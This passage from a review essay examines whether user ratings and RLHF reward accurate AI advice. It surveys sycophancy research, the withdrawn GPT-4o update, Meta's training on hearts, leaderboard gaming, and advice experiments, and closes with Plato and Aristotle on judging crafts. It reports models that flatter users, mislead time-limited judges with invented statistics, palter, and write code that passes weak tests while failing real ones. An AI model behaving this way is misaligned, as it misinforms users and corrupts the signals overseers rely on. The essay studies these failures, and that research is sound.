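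Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had another AI model label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

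Another test used 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up compared a persuasive answer endorsing each misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the full correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the alternative was an unexplained statement that the user was wrong, the false answer scored higher 95% of the time. A model trained on that comparison would learn to avoid contradicting users without explanation, which is reasonable, but it might learn to avoid contradicting them at all.

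Using this reward model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too. When the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of several answers from an older model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

Raters can also reward errors when they have no opinion to flatter. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained a small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another to write computer programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

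| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of all answers approved, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot ranking | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests imitating how people check code | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

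The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. After training, the reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing made-up statistics and more consistent arguments. Its judges were like the assembly in the *Gorgias*, which couldn't tell the orator from the doctor.

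Wen and colleagues used small models and strict time limits, and someone with an hour and access to a library might have caught more of the errors. But people who rate chatbot answers in everyday use often spend less than three minutes on them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related shift after RLHF in an AI assistant that advised people in a simulated marketplace. RLHF encouraged all four ways of misleading people that the paper covers: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with selectively chosen truths. Paltering also did more damage to people's decisions after RLHF than before it, while weasel words did less. An adviser who palters would do well if each sentence were checked separately, so a fair test of advice also has to consider what the adviser left out.

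### Training on hearts

The raters in these experiments were mostly paid workers and volunteers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes training at Meta on the reactions of actual users, who can attach a heart to any reply from the company's chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was zero, moderate or high. All three were also trained on scores for helpfulness and safety.

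In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the high-weight version received 28% more. Hearts are so rare that 28% more means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score dropped by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the high-weight version. This score also comes from a model of people's preferences, those of trained annotators. So the experiment shows that users' and annotators' ratings can conflict, but it doesn't directly measure how many answers were wrong.

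The high-weight version also said goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing it rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and sometimes the chatbot said goodbye on every turn to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues add that their reward model seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, although users sometimes gave hearts to answers they believed were correct.

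### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the problem because it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past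 conversations, among other things, and OpenAI doesn't report testing each change's effect on sycophancy separately.

User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

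The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and other signals, including user feedback, had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. User feedback contributed to the fault and also helped to reveal it, since a person who enjoys one flattering reply may complain after receiving many over a weekend.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This replaces users' immediate approval with their later approval. The change should help when users eventually find out that they got bad advice, but not when a user quits his job after a chatbot praises his business plan and then blames the economy when the business fails.

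### Rankings based on votes

Users' preferences also determine which AI models look best to the public. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and later called LMArena, anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. The formula gives more credit for beating strong opponents, so it doesn't favour models that faced weak ones, as a simple count of wins would.

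A high score means voters tend to prefer a model's answers. Developers can raise the score by making answers more accurate or by changing other features that attract votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To illustrate with invented figures, if a company entered 27 equally good versions and chance moved each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest score would probably be about 20 points too high.

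They also found that the site shared its data unequally. Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received less than a third. Training on the site's data improves a model's performance on similar questions. In one experiment, increasing the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test built from such questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. Some of their recommendations, such as publishing every score, would help smaller competitors but also make the ranking more informative for everyone.

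Meta also acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the ranking, The Decoder reported. The ordinary version scored much worse when Meta submitted it. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its earlier rank was therefore choosing a different model from the one ranked.

Even honest votes may not reliably rank the leading models. MIT's *Study* (2026) describes research at the university showing that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which models rank highest. This could happen when the top models are nearly equal, and then choosing the wrong one matters little unless a company pays much more for the top-ranked one.

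Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, checked 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included a line that Dorothy never says in *The Wizard of Oz*. A careful judge would disagree with about as many votes if they were coin tosses, but the figure depends on how Surge AI chose the 500, and many of them may have been matters of taste. Surge AI also has an interest in the result, because it runs a rival ranking based on the judgement of experts who read the answers closely. Expert graders should catch more false claims, but they are still giving ratings, and someone has to check that the experts are good.

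### The case for ratings

Users give ratings for free, in enormous numbers, and on whatever they are asking about that day. A fixed exam, by contrast, soon goes out of date, and developers can train their models on its questions. Singh and colleagues criticise Chatbot Arena partly because they want to repair it, and they say in a presentation of their work that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right.

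Ratings also cover advice that has no answer key, and they matter even when there is one, because a fully correct answer can still be useless to the person who asked. A user who asks for a gentler way to word a letter of complaint, or for an explanation of a mortgage that she can follow, knows better than any examiner whether she got it. Han and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators, whose guidelines may not reflect what ordinary users want.

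There is good evidence that ratings carry some information. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. New users who gave hearts more often were also more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. These results show that hearts predict what users like and whether they stay, but not whether the advice was right. The studies by Sharma and colleagues are more relevant to accuracy, because participants tended to prefer truthful answers. OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

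This is a strong case for collecting ratings but a weaker one for training heavily on them. A reviewer who reads 1,000 thumbs-down ratings can separate the wrong answers from the unwelcome ones before acting on them. RLHF trains the model to avoid both unless some other part of the training distinguishes them.

### Training on checkable answers

The main alternative is to reward answers that pass a check against ground truth. Software compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's program on test cases. A correct answer might score 1 and a wrong one 0, whether or not it flatters the user. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to be right or wrong, the formula then gives about one wrong answer in 22,000.

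As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. This is some of the clearest evidence that the problem was in the rewards, since the training method was otherwise the same.

The check has to be thorough, though. The programming reward in their main experiment was also an automatic check, but it used only the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model produced programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. The programs were also more tangled, so people who couldn't follow the code relied on simple tests of their own, which the programs often passed too. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its human judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program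 from before training. Shapira and colleagues regard a checkable reward that favours wrong answers as a mistake in specifying the check. A developer can fix this by writing better tests, whereas a reward model that has accurately learned a human bias is working as intended.

Choosing answers for their truth also can't help if the model never gives a truthful one. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to defend misconceptions, had it write 4,096 answers for each, and selected among them with a judge that always preferred a truthful answer. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With the Claude 2 reward model as the judge, about 75% were.

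A larger limit is that most questions people ask an adviser have no answer key. Nobody can write a test that settles whether a woman should forgive her brother, and even the answer to a medical question may not be known for years. Someone also has to supply the key, as three to five people with no time limit did for the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. And a final answer can be right while its explanation is false or too technical to follow, so a developer who checked only final answers would still need a way to judge the explanations.

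Training on checkable problems might make a model more honest about other things too, or the model might be rigorous about algebra and still overpraise users' business plans. Developers can find out only by testing the advice itself.

### What developers say they do

According to OpenAI's account of its reward signals in 2025, correctness and users' approval both count. How the model behaves when they conflict depends on their relative weights. After the withdrawal, the company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release over such problems on the basis of its testers' judgement, even when trials with users looked good.

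In March 2026, Stanford-led researchers reported that people trust and prefer chatbots that affirm them, and warned that this gives companies an incentive to leave sycophancy in place. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, reports that no company commented directly on the study, but that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told O'Brien that a real solution might require companies to retrain their models to prefer different answers. She also suggested a simpler step, instructing chatbots to challenge users more, for instance by starting a reply with "Wait a minute". A developer could add that instruction quickly, but if users disliked being challenged and the developer trained its next model on their ratings, the training would work against the instruction.

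## Experiments that compare how AI advice is rated with how accurate it is

Training on ratings would do little harm if users reliably rated accurate advice higher. Experimenters can test this by giving people advisers whose accuracy is controlled, on questions with known answers, and recording which advisers people follow and how they rate them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported four such experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

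### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In the first three experiments, undergraduates at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

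The third experiment had 420 students, about half of whom had conversations while the rest saw a one-line hint. Some learned the correct answer after each question and some didn't. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. These are the shares of students who switched to it after a conversation:

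| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

Since the adviser was wrong on this question, a lower figure is better for the students. When students received feedback, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been sure of. Their trust was reasonable, because the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, but it left them worse off on the fifth. Students who had seen their adviser fail four times were much less likely to give up the correct answer.

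Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The bad adviser's higher figure, 48% against 38%, could easily be chance, since it comes from only 97 students. The second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, used a fifth question that the students were unsure about. They adopted the adviser's answer 90% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

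In the first experiment, 123 other students did the same task with feedback, and the figures were 95%, 80% and 61%. So even students who had just watched an adviser make four mistakes followed it more often than not when they were unsure. Trust was high from the first question and fell mainly when people learned that the adviser had been wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start wary and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable.

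The students without feedback did notice some errors as they happened. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted false answers were no more wary of the adviser on the fifth question. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

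People were also better at resisting false answers when they were confident of the truth. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that being right made the AI only about 1 percentage point more persuasive with people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points more persuasive with people who were 90% confident. These results partly support Socrates' argument in the *Charmides* that only a doctor can test a doctor. Confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, though, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

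These results probably overstate how easily a chatbot could mislead someone about something important. Nobody paid the students for correct answers, and few people care much about a probability puzzle. The model was also told to defend an assigned answer, while an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are accidental and it may drop them when a user objects. On the other hand, ordinary users seldom see the correct answer a minute after getting advice.

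### How people rated those advisers

After the fifth question, the students rated their adviser on scales from 1 to 7. When they had received feedback, they judged fairly well how often it had been wrong. Their average scores were 3.0 for the adviser that had been right on the first four questions, 4.6 for the one right on half of them, and 5.6 for the one wrong on all of them. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5, respectively. The first adviser might have scored higher if it hadn't argued for a wrong answer with about half the students on the fifth question.

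Without feedback, the ratings were less informative about accuracy. Students rated how often the adviser was wrong at 3.0 for the always-right adviser and 4.0 for both of the others. So they could tell that the always-right adviser was better, but they couldn't tell the adviser that was wrong half the time from the one that was always wrong. Their willingness to follow the adviser's advice in real life didn't differ significantly between the three.

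This is evidence that ratings can track accuracy even when users never see the right answers. The students' behaviour in the same experiment didn't track accuracy at all, so a developer would learn slightly more about the advisers from the ratings than from which answers the students adopted. But the ratings may partly reflect that behaviour, because someone who has just taken an adviser's word has a reason to think well of it.

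The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser, now GPT-5, with human ones. It recruited 386 adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, some of whom played the adviser. Everyone seeking advice learned the correct answer after each conversation. The AI persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the human advisers in 65%. On the last question, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which don't differ significantly.

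People also rated the AI, but not the human advisers, as more reliable after a perfect record. The human advisers had argued for whichever answer they were given, and often explained it badly. When defending a correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A listener might well conclude that such an adviser had been right by luck.

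The AI was also more likely to win users over when it flattered them in its first message, with odds about two and a half times as high. This estimate adjusts for how strongly the user initially disagreed, but the experimenters didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference.

### An assistant told to put accuracy first

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users like an assistant that doesn't give in. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing its written instructions. They instructed one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions.

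Naveed and Fain first ran automated tests on the four versions. In one, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answer to a factual question and favoured a different one. In another, the assistant answered exam questions with no user challenging it. The table also shows how much the assistants helped people improve an email in a later study.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct on exam questions | Average improvement in emails, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
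|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 53.0% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 53.6% | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 53.6% | 0.24 |

The instructions affected whether the model stuck to a right answer when someone pushed back, but they hardly changed how many exam questions it got right.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans each use one version of the assistant to discuss three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first assistant lower than the default, with averages of 3.76 against 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 against 4.26 for trust. They also found it less respectful than any other version. The two agreeable versions scored no higher than the default, possibly because the default already flatters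 a good deal. On one set of questions with two possible answers, the default took the user's side 71.7% of the time, while an assistant that ignored the user's views would do so about half the time.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but ratings in conversations about policy, where there was no agreed answer. Nobody in the study rated an assistant for defending a fact, so the results don't show that people prefer an assistant that gets things wrong. Someone who wants to talk over the four-day week may reasonably be annoyed by an assistant that finds a problem with every argument. Naveed and Fain also point out that the accuracy-first instructions may have made the assistant colder, and they can't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement.

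People ended up less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the default. The difference across all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they ran. If the difference is real, it may be a benefit, since people are often too sure of their views on policy, though losing confidence is probably unpleasant.

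The emails came from a separate study in which 198 people wrote to a shop that had sent them the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours, then revised their drafts after getting feedback. Those with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, and those with the mildly agreeable one about 7. Another AI model graded the final emails without being told which assistant each writer had used, and their quality didn't differ significantly between the four versions. Complaining about headphones may be too easy a task to show the harm done by flattering feedback.

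### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

An assistant can mislead people by agreeing with them even if everything it tells them is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) use a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960 to explain how. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and must work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then ask about sequences that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even.

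Suppose a player thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers", and that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. She mentions the narrower rule to a chatbot, which offers 8-10-12. If she assumes the chatbot picked this at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, she will consider it ten times as likely under the narrower rule and become 91% sure of that rule. A second such example makes her 99% sure. But the chatbot picked both examples to fit her guess, so they were not evidence for either rule.

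Another player with the same doubts mentions "any even numbers". The chatbot will usually show him something like 4-20-6, and he will drop the narrower rule. If half the players mention each rule, their average belief in the narrower one stays at exactly 50% after one example, although most of them are now much surer of themselves. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that players who reason perfectly from examples chosen this way get no closer to the truth on average, though each becomes surer of their guess. This happens even without vanity or wishful thinking, as long as players are mistaken about how the chatbot picks its examples.

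The experiment had 557 participants, who each saw three sequences and made a guess after each one. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with different instructions for different groups.

| How the chatbot behaved | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the player's thinking, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
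| Showed even numbers that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 between the first and last guesses among players with the ordinary chatbot, and by 9.5 points among those whose examples always fitted their guess. It fell by 56.8 points among players who saw random sequences, although they found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. Most players who saw random sequences still hadn't found the rule, so their loss of confidence was justified.

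More people dropped out of the group that saw random sequences, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess. Even if a sixth of the random-sequence group had left before guessing, and all of them would have failed, that group's success rate would still have been about 25%. The dropout may also suggest that users are less willing to put up with the most informative chatbot. But the study didn't ask players to rate the chatbots, so we don't know whether they would have preferred the one that misled them.

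### Affirming advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did ask for ratings in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, their Stanford-led research on chatbots that affirm their users. They studied advice that matters more to people than number puzzles.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former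 supervisor's signature onto a document.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how affirming advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed either to affirm them or not to. In all three, people rated the affirming advice about 9–15% higher for quality. They also trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again.

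Affirming advice in the live chat made people feel about 25% more in the right about their quarrels and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, compared with people whose chatbot hadn't affirmed them. In letters to the other person, 50% of the affirmed group apologised or admitted fault, versus 75% of the others.

One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how strongly people believed they were in the right. This suggests that agreement can win people over without warmth, which bears on the question Naveed and Fain couldn't answer. In another experiment, people rated the same replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

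How far these results concern accuracy depends on whether the users were in the wrong. The only evidence of that in the imagined quarrels is a vote by strangers on the internet, and nobody judged who was wrong in the live chats. Some of those 800 people must have been right about their quarrel. For them, an affirming chatbot was correct, and a critical one might have pressed them into an apology they didn't owe. The experiment shows that affirmation makes people more convinced they are right, whether or not they are.

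There was also no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. So part of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking the critical replies rather than especially liking the affirming ones.

### The objection about Reddit

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Cheng and colleagues' human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to be argumentative. Chatbots would look less unusual if compared with friends or colleagues, who might be much gentler. The quarrels also came from posts where the forum had condemned the writer, so the human approval rate for them was 0% by construction, and any approval from a model would exceed it.

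Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, and report similar results when paid online workers judged the quarrels instead. That concern doesn't affect their three experiments, which compare one group of participants with another and need no human baseline. It also doesn't affect one of Naveed and Fain's results. They gave their default assistant 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side, and it cleared both sides of blame in 24.6% of them.

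Maier and colleagues compared AI with human advisers more fairly. They offered participants a ticket in a lottery with a real £97 prize and asked how much of any winnings they would give to a malaria charity. Some decided alone, and others decided after a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. Everyone knew which kind of adviser to expect. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who acted as advisers.

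The AI affirmed what the person meant to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The AI never directly challenged the person, and the human advisers did so in 3% of chats. So the difference between chatbots and people also appears outside Reddit.

People also rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this would put the average AI adviser above about 82% of the human ones. People rated the AI's advice higher in quality too, although they could see that it was more inclined to agree with them. With both kinds of adviser, people who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative.

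The AI may also have been rated well partly because it gave fuller advice. It averaged 525 words per chat, compared with about 65 for a human adviser, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no particular knowledge of malaria.

None of this clearly changed how much people gave. Those who consulted the AI decided to give £25.80 on average, those who consulted a person £28.30, and those who decided alone £30.40, but these differences could be due to chance. When the AI suggested an amount in a chat, the average was about £37, almost the same as for the human advisers. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. The model seems to have adapted its advice to the people it was talking to.

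Only 64% of the people who chatted with a human believed the researchers' assurance that they had, but the main results were the same among those who believed it. The larger problem for comparing ratings with accuracy is that there is no correct amount to give. The study therefore can't show which adviser gave better advice, only that people can rate one far above another when the advice leads to much the same decision.

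### Signs that users respond to quality

*Tailored to you* (2026) gives evidence that people don't simply reward agreement. Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice, which shows that users notice poor reasons. The result is weaker evidence that users would reject bad advice backed by good-sounding reasons, which is what Jones and colleagues' wrong advisers gave.

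*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants, in which experts compared AI answers to personal questions with the top-voted Reddit replies. The experts ranked the AI answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth, so ordinary users' high ratings of AI advice are not necessarily a mistake. However, the experts ranked the older GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, which suggests that more flattering advice can still appeal to experts. The experts' rankings also reflect only how the advice seemed to them, and nobody followed the people who had asked the questions to see what helped.

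People can also reject good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate, and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice over time. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's recommendation against one's own view. A falling acceptance rate would therefore be poor evidence that an adviser was getting worse.

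Jones and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they controlled whether the advice was correct and then asked recipients to rate the adviser. They found that ratings follow accuracy fairly well when people learn the answers and only roughly when they don't. Naveed and Fain, and Cheng and colleagues, found that people approve less of an assistant that disagrees with them, at least on policy and personal quarrels. The evidence suggests that users mostly can't check the advice and like being agreed with. None of these studies shows that users prefer an answer they know to be false.

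### From an accurate answer to a good result

Even advice that is accurate and well liked may not help. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but this didn't improve their well-being.

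Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. It also reports that 60% of people said they had followed the advice even on severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, though this figure is self-reported. Two weeks is also a short time in which to judge much good advice. Someone who sees a doctor about a mole on a chatbot's advice may feel more anxious two weeks later, but be alive ten years later because of the visit. Well-being after two weeks is a better test of advice about sleep than of advice about changing careers.

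Longer trials find a similar gap between enjoying an AI and benefiting from it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which people talked with AI for a month, and in some groups the AI tried to build a relationship with the user. People felt more positive at first, but the effect faded over time. After a month there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected even a fairly small benefit. Users' ratings from the first week would have overstated how good this AI was for them.

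*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes several studies, the longest of which randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. If agreeable advice makes talking to other people feel harder, as the paper's title states, a user may blame her friends rather than the chatbot and rate the chatbot highly.

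Bean and colleagues found that language models identified medical conditions far better on their own than people did when using them. A model working alone gets a full written description of the case, but a patient has to decide what to mention and how to interpret the reply.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model names the right condition in 90 of 100 cases when it has a full description. Patients mention everything important in only 60 cases, and the model gets 54 of those right. In the other 40 it has less information and gets 10 right. That makes 64 correct answers, but the model usually lists several possibilities, and patients pick out the right one only half the time. So only 32 of the 100 patients learn what is wrong with them, although the model would have scored 90% on a written exam. A better model could raise the 90, but most of the loss comes from incomplete descriptions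 and from patients picking the wrong possibility. Asking patients about symptoms they hadn't thought to mention and telling them plainly which possibility was most likely would help more.

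## What can serve as the standard when answers are disputed or depend on the person's aims

A patient reading a list of possible diagnoses usually can't tell which one he has, but a musician trying out a new flute is much better placed to judge it. Plato let the flute-player judge the flute-maker's work, though he didn't trust a crowd to choose its own doctor.

### The user as judge

In Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930–37), Socrates distinguishes the person who uses a thing from those who make or paint it. A painter can paint a horse's bit and a smith can make one, but only a horseman understands what a good one is like. Socrates reasons that things are good or bad for a use, and the user learns from experience how well they serve it. The flute-player therefore tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker follows his orders. By listening to the player, the maker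 gets a correct belief about what makes a flute good, but only the player has knowledge of it.

The case for letting the recipient judge is strongest when the answer depends on the recipient's aims. If a flute responds badly in a good player's hands, the maker can't claim it is still an excellent flute.

But the player differs from other recipients because he has learned to use the flute. Elsewhere Plato has Socrates say that a weaver should judge a shuttle, a lyre-player a lyre and a navigator a ship, and they too have learned to use what they judge. A child who hasn't learned to play might prefer the shiniest flute. In the *Republic*, the painter's audience is people who know nothing about a craft and judge by shapes and colours, and an imitator gives them whatever looks beautiful to them.

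Aristotle requires less of the judge than Plato does. In the *Politics*, he says that people can recognise the products of some arts without knowing how to make them. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. The pilot is a trained user, like Plato's flute-player, but the guest needs no training to judge the meal.

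Aristotle also defends the right of ordinary citizens to elect officials and hold them to account by pointing to their numbers. Different listeners understand different parts of a piece of music, he argues, so together they may judge it better than a single good critic. He compares this to a feast to which many people contribute, but admits that it isn't clear whether the argument holds for every group.

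The arithmetic of voting supports his caution. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person is right only 40% of the time. A large vote therefore improves accuracy when individuals are better than chance, and reduces it when most of them share a bias, such as preferring answers that match their own views.

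Aristotle's guest judges a meal he has already eaten, whereas the cook in Plato's *Theaetetus* predicts whether a guest will enjoy a meal before it is served. So a diner who doesn't know the menu should ask the cook which dishes he is likely to enjoy, but if guests keep leaving their food, the cook should ask them what went wrong.

The guest can also judge only some of what matters about the meal. He may enjoy oysters that make him ill by morning. Someone who lives in a house knows that the bedroom is cold but may not know that the beams are rotting. A player can find most of a flute's faults in an afternoon, but it may take a client thirty years to discover that pension advice was bad.

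### Aims, facts and predictions

The flute-player's aim is to get stronger low notes. The flute-maker finds that the bore is too narrow, which is a fact about the flute, and predicts that widening it will help. The player has no special authority about the bore, and the maker has none about how the flute ought to sound. Both can find out whether the prediction was right by trying the altered flute.

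The same division applies to Watson's patient with chronic pain, who couldn't travel to see his grandchildren for six months if he had the operation. Watson thinks the patient is better placed than the surgeon to weigh the medical benefit against the visits. The grandchildren may be at an age when they change quickly, or their parents may be struggling financially and need his help.

| Part of the decision | Who is better placed to judge | What could show a mistake |
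|---|---|---|
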